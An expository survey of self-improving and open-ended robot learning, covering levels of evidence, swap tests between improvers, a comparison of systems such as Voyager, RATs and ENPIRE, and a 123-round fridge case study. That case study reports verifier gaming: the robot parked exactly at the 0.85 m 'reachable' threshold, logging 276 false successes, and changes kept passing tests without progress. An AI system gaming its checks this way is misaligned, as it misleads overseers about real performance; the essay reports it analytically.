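Suppose a robot is learning to grasp mugs. It drops a few dozen, trains on the recordings and drops fewer. The policy has changed, so the learner has improved. The system then finds that it has few recordings of mugs slipping after the lift. It changes the improver by rewriting its sampling rule to collect more of those attempts, and it keeps the new rule for plates and glasses. The rule doesn't control the robot directly, so it is useful only if the policies trained with it turn out better.

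The same software can belong to the learner or the improver, depending on its use. A world model is part of the learner when the robot uses it to plan a movement, and part of the improver when it generates imagined practice for training. Likewise, a stored program is part of the learner if it contains a grasp, and part of the improver if it contains a schedule of experiments.

### Four levels of evidence

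Han and colleagues grade claims about self-improvement from L0 to L3.

| Level | What the evidence shows | The grasping robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | adaptation that a reset erases | tightens its grip on a slipping mug, then starts the next attempt as before |
| 1 | retained ability | grasps better in later, separate attempts |
| 2 | an inherited change to the learning process | keeps its new sampling rule and trains later policies with it |
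| 3 | a revised process that teaches better | gains more from practice under the new rule than under the old one |

OpenAI's robot hand provided evidence for two of these levels. At level 0, it learned to flip the cube faster within a trial and lost that speed when the researchers erased its memory. At level 1, the trained policy that made this adaptation possible persisted from trial to trial. The levels therefore apply to a particular claim and experiment rather than to a robot as a whole.

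Level 2 doesn't require the change to be an improvement; only level 3 tests for that. A robot that adopted a worse sampling rule and used it to train its next policy would still meet level 2.

### Testing the improver

For level 3, researchers need to give copies of the same learner to the old improver and the revised one. Both work within the same budget, and the resulting learners then take a test on tasks that played no part in developing either improver. The gain from improver $\varphi$ is

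$$G(\varphi; x_0, B, \mathcal{T}) = J_{\mathcal{T}}\big(U_{\varphi}^{B}(x_0)\big) - J_{\mathcal{T}}(x_0)$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting learner, $B$ the budget, $\mathcal{T}$ the set of test tasks and $J_{\mathcal{T}}$ the score on them. $U_{\varphi}^{B}$ stands for everything the improver does to the learner within the budget. The advantage of the revised improver $\varphi'$ is the average difference in gain over starting learners, groups of tasks and repeated runs:

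$$\Delta G = \mathbb{E}\big[G(\varphi'; x_0, B, \mathcal{T}) - G(\varphi; x_0, B, \mathcal{T})\big]$$

An example with invented numbers shows why both improvers need to start from the same learner. A robot's grasping success rises from 40% to 60% under its original improver. The system then revises the improver, and success rises from 60% to 75% in the next round. The revision looks good because 75% is the robot's best score yet, but the revised improver also started with a better learner. The table shows what happens when both improvers start from the same one.

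| Starting learner | After the original improver | After the revised improver | Difference in gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% (+20) | 52% (+12) | −8 |
| 60% | 78% (+18) | 75% (+15) | −3 |

The revision made the improver worse by 5.5 points on average. The robot reached 75% because it began the second round with a good policy, and it would have reached 78% if the system had not revised the improver. The drop in the robot's actual gains, from 20 points to 15, could not have shown that the revision did harm, because progress often slows as the remaining failures get harder.

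When both improvers start from the same learner, the starting score cancels out of $\Delta G$, but researchers still need to report it. If the old improver lowers a learner's score by 10 points and the revised one lowers it by 2, $\Delta G$ is +8 even though both make the learner worse. Han and colleagues therefore also require the revised improver to raise the learner's score above its starting value.

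They propose running the test in two ways. In the first, both improvers receive the same recordings, which shows how well each one uses data. In the second, each collects its own recordings within the same limits on robot time, computing and human help. The new sampling rule for slipping mugs could show no benefit in the first version, because it only changes which recordings the robot collects.

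The token budget has to include the tokens used by the improvement process itself. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) compared self-improvement methods for software agents and counted all the tokens they used. Keeping a short set of notes matched or beat three more elaborate methods in accuracy and used 66–71% fewer tokens on average. Those three methods used most of their extra tokens to check proposed changes.

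Independent test tasks matter because a system can keep passing its own checks without making progress. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes a simulated robotics project that ran for 123 rounds. The adopted changes kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the target task.

### How often researchers run the test

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call a comparison from the same starting point a swap test. They read 114 studies of self-improving AI systems, 26 of which claimed to have produced a better improver. Twenty-three of those 26 reported some related comparison, but only four compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with matched budgets.

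A more common experiment lets the improver change in one run and freezes it in another. The survey's example is HyperAgents, a system whose agents can edit the agent that improves them. It wrote rewards for a simulated four-legged robot, and its median test score over five runs was 0.372, compared with 0.213 over five runs with the improving agent fixed. Letting the improver change helped over the whole run, but this doesn't show that the final improver would beat the first one from the same start, because the two setups produced different learners along the way.

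*Improve How You Improve* (2026), a study of robot navigation, comes closer. It took snapshots of an improver at different stages and had each revise the same two navigation programs. In another experiment, an improver that could revise itself while working on a goal reached 60.9% success, compared with 57.7% for a fixed improver. Distinguishing this 3.2-point gain from chance would take roughly 1,800 independent episodes for each improver, or fewer if both faced the same episodes.

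The best evidence from real robots concerns single parts of the improver. In RLER, the reward comes from a model that estimates the probability of success, and the system refits this model to the policy's latest attempts between rounds. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* reports that two rounds raised a real arm's success rate from 64% to 84% on one task and from 60% to 86% on another. The final rates were 8 to 12 percentage points higher than with a fixed reward model. The survey counts this as an improvement in the learning procedure, but the rule for refitting never changed, so it is weaker evidence that a robot can find better ways to learn.

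### Seven systems compared

Han and colleagues discuss Voyager and RATs as examples of retained ability, and DrEureka and ENPIRE as examples of revising the learning process, but they don't assign levels to individual systems. The table lists the first pair at level 1 and the second at level 2, and marks these placements "survey". Placements marked "inferred" use the same criteria for systems that the survey doesn't group this way.

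| System | What changes | What stays frozen | What persists | Effect on later learning | Highest level supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | skill programs, task lists | GPT-4, prompts, verifier | programs and lists | new programs call old ones, and the lists guide proposals | 1 (survey) |
| RoboGen | a solution for each task | GPT-4, prompts, three learning methods | tasks and solutions | none on the next task | 1 (inferred) |
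| GenSim | task library, policy | GPT-4, prompts, acceptance rule | library and policy | the library shapes proposals, but the policy's results don't | 1 (inferred) |
| Automatic domain randomization | policy, simulator ranges | rule for changing the ranges, list of parameters | policy and ranges | the ranges set the next training conditions | 1 (inferred) |
| DrEureka | reward code, simulator ranges, policy | GPT-4, prompts, learning algorithm | reward, ranges and policy for one task | the reward and ranges train the final policy | 2 (survey) |
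| RATs | skills, success records, lessons | Gemini, scoring formula | library and records | records guide task choice, and new programs reuse skills | 1 (survey) |
| ENPIRE | training code, policy, notes | coding model, success test, resets, safety limits | code, policy and notes | the code trains later policies, and the notes help with another task | 2 (survey) |

Four of the five systems at level 1 generate their own tasks. The two at level 2 work on tasks that people chose.

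RoboGen barely reaches level 1, because each policy it trains can repeat only its own step of one task. The evidence is stronger for Voyager and RATs, whose stored skills helped with tasks they had not practiced.

The boundary between automatic domain randomization and DrEureka is the least certain, since both change the simulator's ranges and then train on them. Han and colleagues say that a system that only accumulates statistics under an unchanged procedure is carrying out that procedure. In automatic domain randomization, the moving end of a friction range looks like such a statistic, because the researchers fixed in advance when it would move and by how much. The case for placing DrEureka at level 2 rests mainly on its reward function, which GPT-4 can write in any form the programming language allows. Someone who counted the ranges as part of the improver could reasonably place both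 systems at level 2. DrEureka's revisions use only simulated results, so the real robot's performance never changes the reward or the ranges.

ENPIRE has the most direct route to level 3, through the notes that its agents carried over from pin insertion to the graphics card. Comparing ten graphics-card searches with the notes to ten without would take about 30 robot-hours, if each search took about as long as the single-robot pin search. The test has to use a different task from the one that produced the notes. HARBOR, which keeps a memory of earlier tuning, cut the time to redesign a reward for stacking three cubes from four hours to 30 minutes. But the task was the same both times, so the memory may have already contained most of the answer.

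### A longer list of tasks

Each task that GenSim added to its library could change the prompt for the next proposal. Because a language model's output depends largely on its prompt, one could argue that each addition slightly revised the proposer.

Han and colleagues reject a similar argument about POET, a 2019 system that evolves training environments together with policies for them. A fixed generator can produce harder and harder environments because its inputs change. POET's growing collection of environments, and the fact that a solution from one can help in another, therefore don't show that the process itself changed. To show that, researchers would have to point to something inherited besides the environments, such as a new rule for choosing them.

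The same reasoning puts GenSim at level 1, because its instructions to GPT-4 were the same for the last task as for the first. Its level would be different if the library also stored conclusions about how to choose tasks, for example that more color-matching tasks no longer help the policy. GPT-4 would then be following a selection rule that the system had written itself. GenSim could not have written this rule, because GPT-4 was never given information about how well the policy was doing.

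### New reward code from the same writer

Eureka, on which DrEureka builds, repeatedly revises its reward code, while GPT-4 and its instructions stay the same. Han and colleagues count the reward function as part of the improver, so in their view a revised reward that trains the next policy changes the learning process even if the model that writes it is fixed.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* divides the system into three layers: a learner that acquires abilities, a learning procedure that trains the learner, and an improver that revises the procedure. Reward code is part of the procedure, and whatever writes that code is the improver. On this view, Eureka repeatedly revises its procedure but never its improver.

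The surveys agree on what Eureka does, but the three-layer description is more informative about its limits. After hundreds of attempts, GPT-4 is no better at writing rewards than it was at the start, and a search for another task begins without anything learned from this one. The improver would improve only if lessons from past repairs made its revisions better on new failures. The survey's definition of recursion also requires the improved improver to use those lessons to produce a still better version of itself. The survey found no controlled demonstration of either step in a physical system.

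### A newer foundation model

Replacing a system's language model can bring larger gains than months of practice. With a different model, ASPIRE's agent solved nearly all of ten test tasks without any stored skills. A coding model that decides how to revise training code is part of the improver, so a newer model may well make the improver better.

The gain still isn't the robot's own doing if people trained and installed the new model. Han and colleagues make the same point about any replacement that engineers build by hand. Such a replacement can pass the level 3 comparison without being evidence of self-improvement, because the system didn't produce it. A fair comparison of two improvers therefore uses the same foundation model for both. It would be different if a robot's improver started training its own next model on the robot's experience and then adopted the result.

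A more capable model isn't always better at making improvements. In one setting of *RSI-Env* (2026), which tests self-improvement in software agents, a model did better on tests of reasoning, knowledge and computer tasks after working on itself than after either of two stronger models tried to improve it. This may be partly due to effort, since the stronger models stopped after one to seven of their 30 hours, while the weaker one used about 25 or more.

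### The case for a looser meaning

Almost no robot is self-improving by the strictest standard. Many researchers use the word more loosely, with good reason. A pianist who practices every day is improving, even without inventing a new way to practice. Someone who owns a kitchen robot mainly wants to know whether it breaks fewer plates than it did last month.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* defines self-improving agents as systems that turn experience into accumulated gains in ability. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) requires only that a system help produce a better version of itself or its outputs, as judged by some evaluator.

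Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, offer the most precise version for robots. The system itself must make and keep the change, the change must depend on what happened when the robot acted, and the robot must score higher on an independent test. Practice in a physics simulator counts. Nobody may write the change into the robot by hand, but its improvement procedure can stay fixed. For the recursive kind, each revised procedure must also produce better results than the one before, across several tasks, and they found no system that had shown this. (They use a scale from L0 to L5 on which L3 means retained gains across several tasks, so an "L3 robot" in their survey may only be at level 1 in Han and colleagues' scheme.)

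The looser meaning also avoids the hardest arguments about boundaries, such as whether a simulator range or a task library belongs to the learner or the improver. Researchers can instead measure whether a robot retained an ability, though they still need a suitable comparison. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) calls a gain self-improvement only when it is measured against a parallel control version. Without a control, the effect of a new camera or easier test objects could be mistaken for learning.

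A drawback of the term "self-improving" is that it may suggest each gain helps produce the next. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between weak self-improvement, which works within a fixed method and brings diminishing returns, and strong self-improvement, in which the ability to improve also improves. Retained ability is evidence only of the weak kind. It is reasonable to call a robot self-improving on that evidence, as long as "recursive" is kept for systems in which the part that makes the improvements also changes.

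A robot can be self-improving in the looser sense without proposing its own tasks. Robots trained with RECAP got better at making espresso and folding laundry by learning from their own attempts, although people chose both tasks.

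## Whether self-proposed tasks make improvement open-ended

Robots that practice only the tasks people give them, like those in RECAP, could run out of things to learn once they do these tasks well. A system that proposes its own tasks might never run out. Researchers often call such systems open-ended, and Voyager uses the word in its title. But people also use it for any program that doesn't stop, which is a much weaker claim.

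### New to an observer, yet learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, give the term a meaning that researchers can test. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as tasks, programs or trained policies. An observer studies the first $t$ of them and then tries to predict a later one, number $T$. The observer's prediction error is $\ell(t,T)$. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions, novelty and learnability:

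$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists\, T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Novelty means that whenever an observer stops studying the sequence, some later artifact is always harder to predict. Learnability means that studying more of the sequence always makes a given later artifact easier to predict. In a table of an observer's prediction errors for an open-ended system (with invented numbers), the errors rise from left to right as the artifacts get later, and fall from top to bottom as the observer studies more.

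| Artifacts studied | Error on no. 100 | Error on no. 200 | Error on no. 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| 50 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 90 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

A television that shows random static fails the novelty condition. Once the observer knows the overall pattern of the noise, no later picture is harder to predict than any other. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, the pictures may stay surprising. But the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so this fails the learnability condition.

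The answer also depends on the observer. In Hughes and colleagues' example, a system designs one new aircraft after another. A mouse can't learn anything from the designs, an engineering student finds them both new and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft finds nothing new. The answer depends just as much on which artifacts are judged. For a claim that a robot's improvement is open-ended, the artifacts should be the robot's abilities at successive stages of training rather than its tasks, because a proposer could write ever stranger tasks for a robot that fails at all of them.

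A process can be endless without being open-ended. A program that draws random mazes of a fixed size can run forever, possibly without ever repeating itself. But it draws every maze in the same way, so an observer who has studied $t$ mazes has the same expected error on maze 1,000 as on maze 1,000,000, and the program does not meet the novelty condition. Diversity also differs from open-endedness, because it describes a collection regardless of order, so shuffling RoboGen's tasks would not change their diversity score.

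Self-improvement doesn't require open-endedness. A robot that folds shirts slightly better every week has retained ability, which is level 1 on Han and colleagues' scale, but its owner can soon predict next week's result. Hughes and colleagues point out that an agent can keep learning forever while cycling through the same few strategies. An open-ended system may also have large gaps in its ability. AlphaZero, a program that teaches itself board games, fits Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness for a human observer, but other researchers found strategies that amateurs could learn and use to beat copies of it at Go.

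POET and OMNI-EPIC, two common reference points, work only in simulation. POET evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them. It makes small changes to the courses and regularly moves agents between them, which let some agents learn to cross courses that direct training could not solve. The changes provide novelty, and because each one is small, an observer can use a course's ancestors to help predict its features. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to level off once its agents can cross every terrain its course format can describe. OMNI-EPIC (2024) allows far more variety because a language model writes its new environments as code. It chooses among them using a model's judgment of what people would find interesting.

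### Four premises

The argument that self-proposed tasks lead to open-ended improvement needs at least four premises:

1. The system proposes tasks that no person listed.
2. The robot masters many of them.
3. Mastering some tasks brings new ones within reach.
4. Nothing fixed limits how far the sequence can go.

| Premise | RoboGen | Voyager | RATs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, for objects on a list | yes, except building and a few other activities | yes, for objects in the scene |
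| 2 | often, in simulation | often | often, by a lenient standard |
| 3 | no | yes | in some traced cases |
| 4 | no | no | no |

The first premise is the easiest to satisfy, though the new tasks may not be very new. In a 50-round RATs run in MolmoSpaces, the proposals covered more than 30 kinds of object but only seven kinds of interaction, mostly pulling and lifting. Someone with a list of the objects could have written down many of these tasks in advance. For the second premise, Zhang and colleagues report ten consecutive play tasks, of which the robot completed seven. A task counted as completed after one success, even if it took three retries, so the robot had arguably not mastered some of them.

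The third premise separates systems that build on their skills from those that only collect them, and RoboGen does not satisfy it. RoboGen proposes tasks without using earlier results, so it draws its thousandth task the same way as its first, as long as GPT-4 and the instructions stay the same. As with the mazes, it fails on novelty however long it runs. Its trained policies also fail on novelty, because it learns each task separately.

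Voyager satisfies the third premise, in large part because Minecraft's rules make some tasks depend on others. Mining iron requires at least a stone pickaxe, for example, so making one gives Voyager access to new tasks. The skill library also helps, since Voyager never reached diamond without it. A household has fewer dependencies of this kind. Opening a microwave lets a robot heat soup, but learning to wipe a table doesn't lead to much else.

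RATs provides better evidence for robots. In round 2 of the MolmoSpaces run, the robot failed to open a side-table drawer, so the system drafted one function to work out which way to pull and another to choose a grasp that suits the pull. The robot later used both to pull a drawer handle, and then to open a cabinet in the final tests. In round 25 it learned to slide a shoe toward itself, and in round 30 it reused the new function on a Bluetooth speaker.

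These chains are only two or three links long. Zhang and colleagues also show matched examples, including opening a drawer, in which RATs succeeded and an agent without the learned functions failed. But they selected the examples, and RATs has a better way of checking and retrying its work than the other agent, so the examples don't show whether practice made the later tasks possible or just easier.

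None of the three systems satisfies the fourth premise. RoboGen starts from a fixed list of objects or from 11 example tasks. Voyager plays Minecraft, which has a finite list of items to collect. Players can also build an almost unlimited variety of things in Minecraft, but Voyager doesn't attempt building tasks.

In MolmoSpaces, RATs writes its programs with 13 ready-made functions, which find objects, plan grasps, move the arm, and open or close the gripper. RATs can combine these into any number of programs, but the kinds of task are limited because none of the functions sets how hard the arm should press. The simulation also limits the tasks. For example, its setup made it impossible to pick up the black cloth.

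Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Suppose a robot teaches itself to turn a dial by one click, then two, then three. Nobody listed the tasks, each one prepares the robot for the next, and the sequence never ends. Yet an observer could predict the whole sequence after watching for an afternoon. The argument also needs the premise that later abilities keep differing from earlier ones in ways the observer has to learn.

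### The case for expecting more

The people who built these systems mostly claim something more modest than open-ended improvement. Wang and colleagues write that their system, RoboGen, can produce "an endless stream" of skill demonstrations if someone keeps querying it. This is correct for task proposals, although their comparison with other task collections covers 106 tasks.

Xian and colleagues reason that a person can ask a foundation model for the ten most useful household tasks, then ask it to split each one into smaller and smaller steps, without writing any task by hand. They want to train one general policy on the results. They also suggest feeding what robots learn about physical contact back into the foundation model. RoboGen doesn't do this, but doing so would change the argument considerably, because the model that proposes the tasks would then learn from the robot's practice.

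In *Intelligent Robot Manipulation Requires Self-Directed Learning*, a position paper for a 2026 workshop, Chen, Sima and colleagues doubt that more demonstrations will be enough for general dexterity, because a robot that only copies demonstrations cannot use feedback from its own attempts. They want robots to set learning goals, acquire skills and judge their own progress, without resets or carefully engineered rewards.

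They use "open-endedness" for the capacity to keep acquiring skills without supervision. A robot could have that capacity and still become predictable. In their example of a self-directed robot, a person assigns the task, such as fetching a snack from a drawer, and the robot sets only the intermediate goals. Their case for learning from experience is strong, but it doesn't depend on the robot inventing its own tasks.

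Supporters have two good replies to the failure of the fourth premise. One is that people can raise every limit. Wang and colleagues designed RoboGen so that newer models can replace GPT-4. RoboGen can already generate some of its 3D objects instead of taking them from a library. Xian and colleagues expect simulators to cover more materials and senses over time.

The other reply is that a fixed limit may not matter for a long time. Go has fixed rules and a fixed board, yet Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, as open-ended for human observers because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could study to improve. The researchers call a system finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions up to some time horizon. A kitchen robot that kept surprising its designers for ten years would qualify for those ten years, whatever its final limit. The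 fourth premise is therefore stricter than it needs to be, since the important question in practice is how soon the limits take effect.

### Limits in the proposer and the simulator

The model that proposes tasks may be one of the first limits on improvement. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset can't keep producing output that is novel to an observer who can model that data. They allow that new information in the prompt could lead the model to combine ideas in new ways, as long as something outside the model tests whether the combinations work. Voyager and RATs come closer to this case than RoboGen because their prompts include the results of earlier attempts.

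*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports a related theoretical result by Zenil that self-training of the kind used for language models can't bring unlimited improvement unless the system builds symbolic models or keeps receiving outside information. A simulator provides outside information, but only about what it simulates. Once a robot can handle everything in the simulator, it learns nothing more by practicing there.

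Simulator errors can also make a system look more open-ended than it is. The five-meter jump of RoboGen's legged robot, for example, was novel, and an observer could have studied it. A robot that kept finding new ways to exploit such errors might meet both of Hughes and colleagues' conditions without getting better at anything in the real world.

Upgrades can address these limits, but people would make most of them. Hughes and colleagues illustrate their definition with a research lab whose papers keep surprising a student who reads them in order. A lab that keeps giving its robot better models and simulators could well be open-ended in this sense, but the robot alone would not be, because its progress would stop when the upgrades stopped.

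### 123 rounds with one fridge

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) fully describes the 123-round project that kept accepting changes without completing its task. Coding agents wrote the robot's programs and skills, and they could find and install outside models for perception and planning. Only people could change the evaluators, the acceptance tests and the system's memory. The main task, which required about 15 steps, was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge in a simulated kitchen. Because people set the tasks, the experiment provides little evidence about proposers, but it is a useful test of whether one improvement leads to another over several weeks.

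The condiments were out of the cameras' view at the start. After people corrected the evaluator to report this, the agent requested a model for choosing viewpoints, found a bug in it, asked for a repair and wrote a skill for looking around. The robot still failed at the fridge task in all 486 attempts. The system accepted 57 changes to its skills, 55 of them in the first 102 rounds. Stricter tests may explain part of this slowdown, since about two dozen changes had passed the earlier tests with no evidence that they helped in new scenes.

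One reason the improvements didn't add up lies in the length of the task. If step $j$ becomes more reliable by $\Delta p_j$, the success rate of the whole task changes by

$$\Delta S = P(\text{reach step } j) \times \Delta p_j \times P(\text{finish after step } j)$$

In the later rounds, only 2.7% of fridge attempts got past the first four steps. Even if the fifth step improved by 50 percentage points and the later steps always worked, overall success would rise by only about 1.4 points. The later steps also produced few failures for the agent to learn from, so it kept repairing the early steps. Of the 57 accepted changes, 51 concerned perception.

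The interface between the agent and the robot was another obstacle. The robot's vision tools could find shelves but couldn't identify the top one. The agent could look at pictures of the failures, and models like it can usually identify the top shelf, but it could pass its understanding to the robot only as code. It ended up with more than 3,000 lines of geometric rules. In 27 attempts to fix two recorded failures, the rules always solved the same one and never the other. When Wang tried a small vision-language model on four pictures, it found the right shelf in all of them. The agents installed such models only after a person suggested it, and the robot's skills never called them.

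The verifier was also flawed. For much of the run, it counted any object within 0.85 meters of the arm's base as reachable. The robot learned to park with the object almost exactly that far away, and 276 recorded successes were between 0.849 and 0.850 meters. The grasps that followed failed because the arm couldn't reach the object.

Better components did not fix the project's problems. In round 76, Wang replaced the agents' language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the newer GPT-6 Astra, but the robot still never completed the fridge task. This wasn't a controlled comparison, partly because the new model ran at a lower reasoning setting. The agents also installed 20 outside models, but the robot used only eight of them. People made 113 repairs to the evaluators, tests and memory, about two for every accepted change.

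This was a single run in one kitchen with no control group, so it can't show that other systems would get stuck in the same way. Some of its problems are arguments for letting a robot choose its own practice. From round 90 to round 102, the results for the fridge and a simpler cabinet task were identical because the simulation kept repeating the same few scenes. A proposer could have supplied new scenes, or had the robot practice grasping without first having to find the top shelf. Wang recommends similar changes, including new scenes in every round and simulations that start at the step being fixed.

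### How long the gains last

The clearest measured plateau comes from AdA, an agent that learns in a simulated 3D world. The world has 25 billion possible task variants, and AdA's curriculum favors the ones the agent can learn most from. Even so, Hughes and colleagues report that novelty began to level off after about a month of training, which they attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. Larger agents and more tasks led to a wider range of abilities, so people could raise the limit.

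Tests of systems closer to robotics ended too early to show whether improvement would continue. Voyager was still finding new items when its test ended. In RATs' MolmoSpaces run, the library grew from six learned functions after ten rounds to 27 after 50, or about one new function every two rounds, with little sign of slowing down. But a larger library doesn't necessarily make the robot more capable, and it used only 14 of the 27 functions in the final tests.

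Zhang and colleagues' comparisons of play with no play all use libraries from 50 rounds. These comparisons show that play had helped by then, but not whether it was still helping at the end. AutoRT ran on real robots for much longer, seven months, but it didn't build on what the robots had learned.

None of the papers on RoboGen, Voyager, RATs and AutoRT follows a robot that proposes its own tasks and keeps learning until its gains level off. A 50-round RATs run uses about 30 million tokens, so a run of 500 rounds looks feasible. Researchers could save the library every 50 rounds and test each version on the same hidden tasks, alongside a library built from random practice. To measure open-endedness as well as improvement, they could show roboticists the first 100 rounds and ask them to predict what the robot will be able to do after 200, 300 and 500. If the predictions were less accurate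 for later rounds but improved when the roboticists had studied more of the run, the robot's learning would be open-ended for those roboticists over that period.
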